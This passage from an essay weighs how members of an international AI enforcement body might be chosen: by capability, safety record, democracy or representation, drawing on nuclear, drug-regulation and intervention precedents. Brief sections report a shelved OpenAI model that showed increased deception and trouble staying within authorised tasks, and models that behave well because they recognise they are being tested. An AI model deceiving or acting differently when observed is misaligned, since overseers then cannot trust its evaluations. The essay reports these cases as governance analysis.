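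On this view, authority also varies by person and subject. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to a government's authority on the safety of drugs. An AI company that understands its models better than the tier does could claim a similar exemption, and it might be the one the tier most wants to restrain. The need for coordination would still apply to the company, because being right about its own models would not end an AI race.

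Stephen Darwall objected in *Authority and Reasons* (2010) that people can do better by following someone's directives without owing that person obedience. A saver who ignores a good financial adviser is foolish but has not wronged the adviser. Similarly, the members of an enforcer tier might be right about every training run and still have no standing to demand that anyone obey.

In *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010), James Pattison addressed a question closer to the tier's, namely who should step in when a government is massacring its own people and several states or organisations could. He ranked candidates mainly by expected effectiveness, meaning how much each would probably improve people's enjoyment of their basic human rights compared with what would otherwise happen. For Pattison, an intervener's legitimacy comes in degrees and also depends on factors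 such as how it fights and whether it reflects the opinions of its own citizens and of the people it hopes to rescue.

Besides strength, effectiveness here requires a suitable strategy, a timely response, a willingness to stay and rebuild, and a reputation for legitimacy, because people who resent an intervener will obstruct it. The equivalent test for an enforcer tier would be which membership most reduces the chance of a catastrophe, after allowing for the projects it drives underground. The best-armed candidates might not be the best choice by this test, because a council of two that every other government distrusted could get fewer tips from whistleblowers and less help from customs officers than a weaker but better-liked group of fifteen.

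Pattison's ranking fits the tier imperfectly because an intervention is supposed to end, while the tier's members would stay in office and, if they had agents, would probably grow stronger every year. If a state has a good prospect of stopping one dangerous project, that is a stronger reason to let it stop that project than to give it a permanent seat.

### Four ways to write the rule

Three legal texts and one proposal show how drafters can use capability to draw up a list of members. India's position differs under nearly every one.

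| Form of rule | Text | Who gets in | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IX | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China | Outside; first test in 1974 |
| Named states | UN Charter, Article 23 | The same five | Elected for two-year terms only |
| Designation of the most advanced | IAEA Statute, Article VI | Ten technical leaders, plus leaders of regions without one | On the Board since 1957 |
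| Control of a bottleneck | Forethought's plan | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany, alongside the Five Eyes | Not a founder |

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after that date, so no government could rush to qualify. The criterion was also fairly easy to check, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. All other parties had to renounce nuclear weapons, and the treaty promised them peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament in return.

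India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff for nuclear-weapon states, and called the test peaceful. It tested weapons openly in 1998. Under Article IX, India could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal, and it has never joined. Yet by the argument about defeat, India should be admitted as a nuclear-weapon state, because it has the weapons the treaty restricts and nobody can realistically take them away.

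Other governments worked around this. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, exempted India from its ban on civil nuclear trade with countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India got much of the commercial benefit of membership without the status. Critics complained that the exemption rewarded India for staying out and building the bomb.

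An AI treaty with a cut-off date would exclude states that became capable later, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty excluded India from its recognised nuclear-weapon states. It would also have no equivalent of a nuclear test to show who had qualified in time. Scher and colleagues note that, because public data are lacking, only some models have confident estimates of the computation that went into them. A developer could qualify with a model it had trained in secret before the date, or falsely claim to have trained one.

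Article 23 of the UN Charter names the permanent members of the Security Council without giving a reason for the choice. The same article sets something like a test of capability for the elected seats, which the General Assembly is to fill by considering first a country's contribution to peace and security, and also geographical distribution. Naming states spares the founders an argument about how to measure capability, and lets them reward friends and punish enemies. France received a permanent seat after spending most of the war under occupation, and neither it nor China would have a nuclear weapon for more than a decade. Germany and Japan lost the war and still have no permanent seats, despite having been among the world's largest economies for decades.

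The council that Scher and colleagues propose also starts with named states, but they give a reason and expect that later members may include states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". Unlike with a bare list of names, an excluded country could at least argue that it met that description.

Under Article VI of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of materials such as uranium. It also designates the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. The agency's full membership elects the remaining governors. The Statute contains no measure of "most advanced", so the outgoing Board decides which members qualify. Technical merit has not always been enough to keep a seat. South Africa, for example,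 lost its seat in 1977.

India has had a designated seat on the IAEA Board since the first Board. It kept the seat after building a bomb because the Statute bases designation on current technical standing and sets no cut-off date. The drafters could probably be this flexible because a governor's seat brings influence over inspections but no right to weapons. If membership of an AI tier brought possession of agents, every new designation would increase the number of members possessing them.

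Under a bottleneck rule, a country qualifies for membership by supplying something that others cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and its machines depend on German optics and lasers. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply specialised chemicals and equipment. Such a country can stop a project by refusing to ship a part, without sending inspectors.

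Choosing members by their control over the chip supply admits countries that train no leading models. It excludes France and India, which have AI companies and many engineers but no comparable control over that supply. A country's ability to make good lithography machines also doesn't show that it can judge whether a model is dangerous.

Forethought does not apply the rule consistently. It excludes Taiwan from the founders for diplomatic reasons, even though Taiwan controls the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain, and it includes Australia and New Zealand because they belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Without Taiwan, the group also lacks the complete supply chain that is supposed to protect it from outside pressure.

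### What to measure

Every form except naming needs a measure of AI capability, and the gap between countries depends on which measure is used. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese chip-makers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese AI company about six months behind the American leaders in late 2025. China would therefore get a seat under a rule based on models but fall well short under one based on chip-making.

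Chips are physical and fairly easy to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its data and China about 15%. The data covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so these shares are rough. Counting by location also credits chips to the wrong country when foreigners rent them, as Chinese customers do in data centres abroad. Companies owned about 80% of the performance in the data, up from 40% in 2019, and they can put their next cluster in a different country.

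All three designs with named members use training compute as the measure, but it is a loose guide to capability. Algorithms and data keep improving, so a newer model is usually more capable than an older one trained with the same compute. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their agreement took effect, a model trained at the agreement's compute ceiling could be much more capable than 2025 models of the same scale.

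A model can also be near the frontier without an enormous training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and gpt-oss-120B, an American one, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Both were near the frontier in 2025, though they took only about four and five times the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Forethought's limit on outside training, 10^27 FLOP, is at least two hundred times what either model took. If governments used that limit to decide who counted as a leading developer, neither model would qualify its maker.

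Compute still matters, because frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips. A country's stock of chips may therefore be a better guide to who will lead in a few years than to who leads now.

Measuring what models can do seems more direct. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of about 154. The confidence interval runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so a country that won or lost a seat by a couple of points would do so partly by luck. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind under the United Kingdom, where it has its headquarters, although its parent company is American. A treaty that gave seats to the countries with the best models would have to decide which country to credit with Gemini.

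A more basic objection, from Lewis's *General capability* (2026), is that no scale of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount, as a degree of temperature does. An index can rank one model above another without showing how much better it is. This is less of a problem for a rule like the IAEA's, which needs only a ranking. A rule that admitted every country "close to" the leader would need to measure the gap between them, and different benchmarks could give very different results.

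Even a simple comparison of countries' AI capability depends on whether one looks at the number of models or their quality. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, American institutions produced 40 notable models in 2024, against 15 from China and three from Europe. But in the same report, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 1.7% in February 2025, down from 9.3% thirteen months earlier, on a ranking based on users' votes.

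Talent is even harder to assign to a country because people move. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* looked at researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. A rule based on talent would also give governments a reason to stop researchers from leaving.

The measure of capability should depend on why the tier needs capable members. If it needs leverage over violators, chips and the machines for making them matter most. Model performance is a better guide to who could soon defeat the rule. On Raz's argument, members need to be able to recognise a dangerous project. None of these figures measures that very well, though talent perhaps comes closest.

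### Races, stale lists and the step from "can" to "may"

A capability rule gives countries that want a seat a target to meet. A rule like the IAEA's, applied to AI models, would reward countries for staying ahead year after year, which would encourage racing, one of the dangers the tier exists to reduce. A compute threshold is easier to game because compute is only a loose guide to capability. A rich government could use 10^27 operations to train a mediocre model and still qualify.

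A bottleneck rule, which would give seats to countries with a hold on the chip supply, would lead countries to compete in the chip industry. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to build its own chip supply. Beijing already has plenty of reasons to build that supply, and the rule would add another.

A past cut-off date or a closed list of names avoids the race, but it leaves a country that becomes powerful later with nothing to gain from cooperating. A rule could reduce this problem by rewarding, for example, skill in inspection or in testing models for danger rather than bigger models. Countries can build up these skills without making the situation worse.

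The ranking may also be out of date within a year or two of the signing. The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of its data as in the two years before. A country that looked far behind when the founders drew up the list could soon catch up with them.

Catching up may also get cheaper. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that only a very large budget can cover today would need about a ninth as much computation in two years. An excluded party that could afford the smaller run, or could copy or steal a member's model, could then do things that had recently set the members apart. More countries could defeat the rule, even though the membership list had not changed.

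Lists of names become outdated even without fast-changing technology. Article 23 of the UN Charter still names the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, although the government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991.

A capability criterion works for choosing a tier's first members, but a successful halt would leave little new evidence for choosing later ones. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, nobody may train a model above 10^24 FLOP, so no country could show that it had overtaken another. The United States and China would keep their seats because of models they trained before the halt.

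Even a correct and current ranking would show only that certain parties can enforce the rule, not that they are permitted to. Capability, in the sense of being able to do something useful, does have some moral weight. Pattison holds that a candidate with no reasonable prospect of success should not intervene, so a lack of capability can disqualify it. If only one state could prevent a disaster, that might also be a good reason to let it try.

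A different kind of argument holds that any state able to defeat the rule must be included in the enforcer tier. This treats the ability to do harm as a qualification for office. The other states may have excellent reasons to admit such a state, but that ability does not entitle it to a seat. They can accept the arrangement as the best available without agreeing that the member has a right to rule them.

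The need for strong enforcers also does not show that they should possess agents. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead enforcement, but would forbid both to build superintelligence. A tier that relied on strength alone might also provoke the behaviour it was meant to stop. Forethought warns that countries outside a project that could become a world government might respond by stealing its models, cutting corners on safety or attacking it. It recommends giving those countries major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

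### The US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue

A capability rule would most likely choose the United States and China first. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents.

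The name of the U.S.-China "super intelligence" dialogue overstates what it offers, since "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

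Before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue would share methods of testing AI and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the meeting as warm, with the disputes over AI chips unresolved. Afterwards Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December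 at the G20 summit in Miami.

The superintelligence dialogue between the United States and China is the nearest real counterpart to the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, but it enforces nothing. The announced terms include no limit on training, no inspections and no authority over any other country. The American government does not want such terms. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

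If the channel works, the two governments might learn to exchange warnings and test results, as members of a tier would also need to do. For now, Washington is using its control over the chip supply against Beijing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

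## Membership by safety record and form of government

The United States and China could enforce a great deal together, but a ranking by chips or models gives other countries no reason to trust either of them with the job. Founders who apply the trustworthiness criterion want such a reason before they give any country a seat. They can judge a candidate by its safety record, which an examiner can check, or by its form of government, from which they infer how it will probably behave. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same country, because an autocracy might supervise its AI laboratories strictly and a democracy might hardly supervise its own.

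### From a club to a test

Medicines regulation offers a precedent for basing trust on a test instead of membership in a club. Many countries cannot assess every drug and vaccine themselves, so their regulators, and the agencies that buy medicines for them, rely on the decisions of regulators they trust. For years, these trusted regulators were called "stringent regulatory authorities". The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a large buyer of medicines, published the first definition in 2008 (World Health Organization [WHO], 2021). Any regulator that belonged to the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) counted as stringent, and nobody had to examine its work. Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan had founded the ICH to align their technical requirements.

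An interim definition in 2017 recognised only regulators that had belonged to the ICH before 23 October 2015. Its cut-off date, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, shut out latecomers however good they were. The exclusion mattered because many international organisations had written the label into their purchasing rules, according to Devex's *WHO's new scheme to globally recognize regulatory authorities*.

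In August 2017, WHO invited comments on a replacement for the old definition of a stringent regulator, and it later named agencies from 56 countries that it would assess over five years. In December 2025, Australia's agency became the last of the old stringent regulators to move to the new list, which then had 41 authorities from 39 countries (WHO, 2025). Indonesia's agency, which the old definition would have excluded, joined at the same time and was the first stand-alone regulator from a middle-income country on the list.

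The change took eight years, even though governments broadly agree about what a good regulator in this field does. Every member of the old group also passed. They may all have deserved their reputation, but WHO's standards include the ICH's own guidelines, which the group's members had helped to write.

### What examiners check, and how they get in

A WHO listing starts with a request from the regulator's government. Assessors rate the regulator on a scale of four maturity levels. To be eligible, it needs at least level 3, which means a stable and well-functioning system. In a revision of its policy, WHO estimated that two thirds of its members' regulators were below that level in 2025. The regulator must also meet the level 4 indicators for each function it wants listed. The assessors then examine its output over time, because a regulator with excellent procedures may not follow them.

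*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes something similar for AI. Its International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Examiners would check whether a country had put the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. The approach is modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering that scores countries on eleven outcomes as well as on their laws. In one version of the standards, a country would have to license training runs above roughly 10^24 FLOP, companies that use large amounts of computation to train AI, and data centres with more than about a thousand AI chips.

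The national regimes that Belfield wants certified would have many of the same requirements. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Belfield expects the duties to grow with the risks. A company might eventually have to submit a structured argument that a training run was acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power plant does, and wait for approval.

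The two proposals differ on who should examine the companies. Belfield's international agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, and might eventually inspect them. Trager and colleagues would leave companies to their national regulators and have the international body check the regulators. That body would examine companies directly only when a government asked, mainly to help countries that could not afford an inspectorate. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to a lift company's and doubted that people would trust a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift. The comparison is awkward for their own design, in which the United States and China would each inspect their own leading companies. They accept this because international inspectors with enough access to judge the most advanced systems would probably also learn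 how to build them.

At WHO, assessors examine the regulator, and a separate advisory committee, chosen for competence and regional balance, reviews their report and recommends whether to list the regulator. An AI body could do the same without showing the committee any model.

How much access examiners need depends on what they are trying to find out. Belfield would start by comparing a company's published safety policy with its conduct, then move to remote checks. An auditor could send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late reply would suggest that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run, but would not reveal the content of the work. Testing a model before its release takes more access, possibly including its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Belfield leaves on-site inspection until last because governments and companies resist it. The IAEA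 took thirteen years after its founding to settle on a model inspection agreement, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

WHO first lists a regulator for five years. A renewed listing has no expiry date, but WHO keeps monitoring the regulator and re-examines it if something causes concern. It can also remove a regulator from the list, and it publishes the reasons. Neither AI proposal depends on an expiry date, because a country that stopped complying would lose trade. In Belfield's plan, it could no longer import the best chips, and a stockpile would not help for long because chips go out of date within years or even months. Trager and colleagues would also have certified countries refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified ones. They suggest making a country's own certificate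 conditional on imposing these penalties, so that governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

These schemes certify that a country is fit to take part in a market, which is a much weaker claim than that it is fit to police others. A regulator that fails WHO's assessment still regulates medicines at home, and each user of WHO's list decides how far to rely on it, whereas a country that failed an enforcer tier's test would have to obey the countries that passed. Belfield concedes that even his chip agreement is open to the complaint made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are likely to resent it. He also expects his agency to consist of American allies, so China could regain access to chips only by satisfying an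 agency it had not been allowed to join.

Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services, because they expected military agreements to come more slowly. An enforcer tier needs to emphasize these state systems, since its members' governments might themselves hold the agents. A certificate covering only civilian companies would not show whether a military laboratory in the same country was reckless.

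### Developers' records and what people make of them

If a tier seated AI companies or contracted its work out to them, their own safety records would matter. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by the large AI developers, already has a membership test that includes safety. Its members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, promise to support the Forum for at least three years, and have a "track record of safety". It can demonstrate that record by publicly acknowledging the risks, publishing guidelines for handling them, supporting outside research and having a review process that could delay or suspend a release.

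A newly founded company could meet nearly all of these criteria in its first year. They require documents and processes but do not cover accidents, near-accidents or whether the review process ever stopped anything.

In 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a report of increased deception and of trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision could count in OpenAI's favour, because the company looked for problems, found them and gave up a release, or against it, because it had trained a deceptive model in the first place. A company that never announced such a failure might have safer models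 or might not have looked as hard, and outsiders cannot tell which from announcements alone.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies could report on the companies' safety records. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

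This is more access than Belfield expected in the early stages of his plan. But the comparison with banks overstates the evaluators' independence. A bank examiner works for a public authority that the bank did not choose, while these developers picked their evaluators and negotiated the terms. Members of a tier that relied on the reports would want the power to appoint the evaluators themselves.

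More access may not settle the argument. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Within a week they counted more than a thousand signatures.

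Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is probably coming regardless of what Anthropic does, and that the world is safer with careful developers at the frontier than without them. On this view, a company that pauses alone mainly gives its place to a less careful one. Later in November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies had this fear. Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back, and added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

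The signers and the company mostly agree about what Anthropic has done, but they disagree about whether to compare it with its competitors or with what the danger requires. The same difference appears in the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, later signed the statement against Anthropic, which is consistent with the index because a company can rank first in a weak field and still be unsafe.

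A ranking is enough if the founders have already decided that some developer must hold agents and only want to find the least bad one. To decide whether any developer should hold them, the founders need a minimum standard, and they have to be willing to select no one if no developer meets it.

### How a good record can mislead

A candidate that knows the test can prepare for it without becoming any safer. Volkswagen sold about eleven million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. An AI model might behave similarly without its developer intending it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI released after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being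 tested, its developer can honestly earn a good safety record and still be wrong about how safe the model is.

Governments can put pressure on whoever examines them. The World Bank abandoned its *Doing Business* ranking of countries in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered the data for China, Saudi Arabia and others. A seat in an enforcer tier would be worth far more than a good place in that ranking, which affected little more than reputations and investment, so governments would have more reason to apply pressure.

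*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) draws on management research to describe two ways certification commonly fails. An organisation can get the certificate without really practising what it stands for, or the programme can fail to achieve its goal. WHO's check on performance over time helps with the first problem, but it would not help if every laboratory faithfully followed a testing standard that missed the real danger.

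The people best able to write the standard often work for the companies that have to meet it. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to open their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies would therefore influence both the standards and the choice of auditors who assess compliance.

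The companies took FINRA as their model, which regulates American brokers on the industry's behalf but answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. A private standard would be a poor entry test for a tier, though arguably better than none, because the incumbents could write in whatever they already do, such as an expensive testing programme, and keep out a careful newcomer that could not afford it. The Frontier Model Forum has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its members pay for it, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

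Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, regard industry capture as a constant danger for standards bodies. They point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its highest body has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so the timber companies can be outvoted. A similar structure could work for an AI standard if the other chambers had enough technical staff to notice when a requirement was empty.

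More basically, a candidate's record with weak systems may reveal little about how it would handle strong ones. A developer can manage a chatbot well for years and learn nothing about containing an agent that is better at computer security than its own staff. Temptation would also change, because the tier would put its members in a position where nobody could stop them. A company or government that has behaved well among equals has never had to show how it behaves in that position, and no examiner can observe it there beforehand.

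WHO limits a similar problem by listing a regulator only for particular functions and types of product. Success with medicines does not automatically count for medical devices, which are more varied and change faster. When WHO extended the scheme to devices, it began with an interim list, as RAPS's *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* reported. A tier could limit its members' certificates in the same way, for example by allowing a member to inspect data centres but not to possess agents. It could also certify a member to hold systems only up to a stated level of capability, and require a new examination for each new level. Even in 2024, Belfield expected a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so a five-year certificate would cover several generations that the examiners had never seen.

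Technical requirements would also need frequent revision. Cihon and colleagues recommend updating them and emphasising criteria that stay useful as the technology changes, such as ethics training for developers. Whistleblower protection would be another lasting criterion, and perhaps harder to fake than ethics training. But the first member to hold a system at each new level will have no record with it.

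### The case for a coalition of democracies

Choosing members by form of government does not require them to have a record with any particular technology. In 2006 the political scientist John Ikenberry, the lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter and others proposed a "concert of democracies" that could authorise the use of force when the Security Council would not. Buchanan and Keohane, who examined the idea closely, would require members to have entrenched civil and political rights, independent courts, and organisations outside the state that can question its policies, as well as elections.

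Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons to expect better decisions from democracies. Their political cultures and constitutions commit them more strongly to human rights. They also have better information, since a free press, organised activists and accurate data make it harder for a government to act on a false belief or hide a failure. An enforcer tier would need both qualities, because its members would have to decide whether a foreign data centre was a threat and admit when one of their own laboratories was.

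Forethought's reasons are more about what members might do with AGI once they had it. It thinks democracies are more likely than authoritarian states to govern AGI through moral reflection, compromise and trade. It also argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear losing its power to the others and would demand checks. It adds that it is fairly unusual for the leader of a democracy to want to be a dictator, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

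To illustrate the argument about the median, suppose that each of nine leaders has a one in ten chance of wanting to rule as a dictator, independently of the others. The chance that at least five of them do is less than one in a thousand. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because economic crises and political movements cross borders. The calculation also assumes equal votes, and in Forethought's plan the United States can pass most decisions on its own. Forethought evidently does not think democracy is enough protection, since it would also spread the project's data centres across the founding countries and give every founder's leadership a switch that shuts them down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the model.

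The secrecy that AI projects require would weaken democracies' advantage in information. The United States was a democracy during the Manhattan Project, but Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president. Voters and journalists knew nothing about the project, so they could not correct mistakes. Forethought has good reasons for wanting its project to have very strong information security, but stronger security would leave the members' free press less able to contribute to safety. Choosing democracies would therefore help most if the tier disclosed more than its security staff would like.

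### Accountability to the people on the receiving end

Even an open democracy answers to its own citizens, not to the foreigners its decisions affect. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democratic states deciding on an intervention may discount the harm to foreigners, including the people they mean to help, and may pursue their own strategic interests in the name of a humanitarian concern, sometimes while sincerely believing in it. For an enforcer tier, the foreigners are the excluded parties. A government would rarely lose votes for denying chips to a hospital system abroad, and it might gain some for crippling a foreign competitor of its own AI companies.

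Buchanan and Keohane's remedy is to hold the coalition accountable before and after it acts. In the proposals they find most plausible, the coalition may start to deliberate only after the Security Council has failed to authorise an intervention, and must warn the Council before acting so that it can reconsider. The coalition may intervene only if there is a massive violation of the most basic human rights, such as genocide. Its members must discuss every option, including non-military ones, and states that doubt the need for force can question those that favour it. The intervening states publicly commit in advance to giving an independent body free access to the country afterwards. That body reports what the intervention did, whether the original case for it was credible, and whether the states acted as they had said they would.

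The Iraq war of 2003 shows why both halves of the remedy matter. The United States and Britain, with free presses and elected legislatures, went to war over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. An AI tier could make the same mistake about a hidden cluster. Under a version of the remedy, its members would first have to show their evidence to sceptical states and explain why withholding chips would not be enough. Afterwards, independent inspectors would examine the site. If they found an ordinary weather-forecasting centre, the members would at least have to answer for it in public, and other states would trust their next accusation less.

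The remedy fits AI imperfectly because questioning takes time, and a model can be copied to another site while states are still debating. An attack may also destroy the evidence that inspectors need. The members could reduce these problems by disconnecting a facility before they damage it and leaving the full hearing until afterwards. They would then need a rule about compensation, which Buchanan and Keohane do not discuss.

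### Why Buchanan and Keohane still reject it

Better accountability would not make the coalition acceptable to the states it leaves out. Buchanan and Keohane expect China and Russia to find it especially repugnant, because it would bypass the Council in which they hold vetoes. One of them attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing about Ikenberry's report, where the Chinese participants criticised the idea vehemently and at length. The draft treaty made matters worse by having members promise not to use force against one another, which would leave democracies free to intervene in other states while exempting themselves.

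Buchanan and Keohane expect this hostility to do practical harm. States that reject the coalition would refuse to help it, for example by denying it use of their airspace, and would press their allies to do the same. Nationalists in powerful non-democratic countries would gain support, and those countries might form new alliances. Cooperation on trade and climate change could suffer. Buchanan and Keohane conclude that making somewhat better decisions than the Security Council is not worth these risks, and they prefer precommitment regimes, which need the consent of the country concerned.

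This verdict depends on a comparison with the Security Council, and AI has no equivalent body. If the alternative to a democratic tier is no tier, the improvement in decisions could be much larger than the one Buchanan and Keohane weighed. But the hostility would also do more harm. China can defeat a rule against agents by building them, without blocking anyone's airspace, and a coalition that treats it as an enemy gives it another reason to build them quickly.

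Forethought tries to reduce that drawback. Countries that stop frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could accept these terms without buying into the project, but it is doubtful that China would believe the commitment, since the countries making it would be the only ones with AGI. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of his partnership, after it has absorbed the remaining projects, so Chinese leaders would have no agreement during the period that frightened them most.

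Founders would also have to decide which states are democratic enough. Buchanan and Keohane observe that strict membership rules shut out important states, while rules loose enough to admit them would undercut the claim that members are reliable. India is a hard case because nobody disputes that it holds competitive elections, yet the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that measures democracy, has classed it as an electoral autocracy since its 2021 report. The Indian government rejects such ratings. A tier that followed V-Dem would exclude about a sixth of humanity on one research institute's judgement. If it admitted India for its elections alone, it would be ignoring the courts, press and civil liberties that were supposed to make democracies trustworthy.

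## Membership by representation of the people affected

If a democracy rating kept India out of the tier, more than 1.4 billion people would have no say over a rule that covers them. Under the representation criterion, this is a fault in the membership itself, however well the members use their power. The designs that name their members are far from meeting the criterion. The nine founders in Forethought's plan have about 9% of the world's population. The United States and China, which would run the council that Scher and colleagues propose, have about 21%, but four in five of those people are Chinese and cannot vote their government out.

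### Affected by a rule, or subject to it

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defended the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that the reason to have people who share a territory or nationality vote together is that their interests are usually linked. If that is the reason, borders only roughly identify the people a decision affects, and they work badly when the decision has large effects abroad.

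The all-subjected principle is narrower. It gives a say to the people who must follow a rule and may be punished for breaking it. A rise in American interest rates, for example, affects a Mexican exporter but does not require her to do anything.

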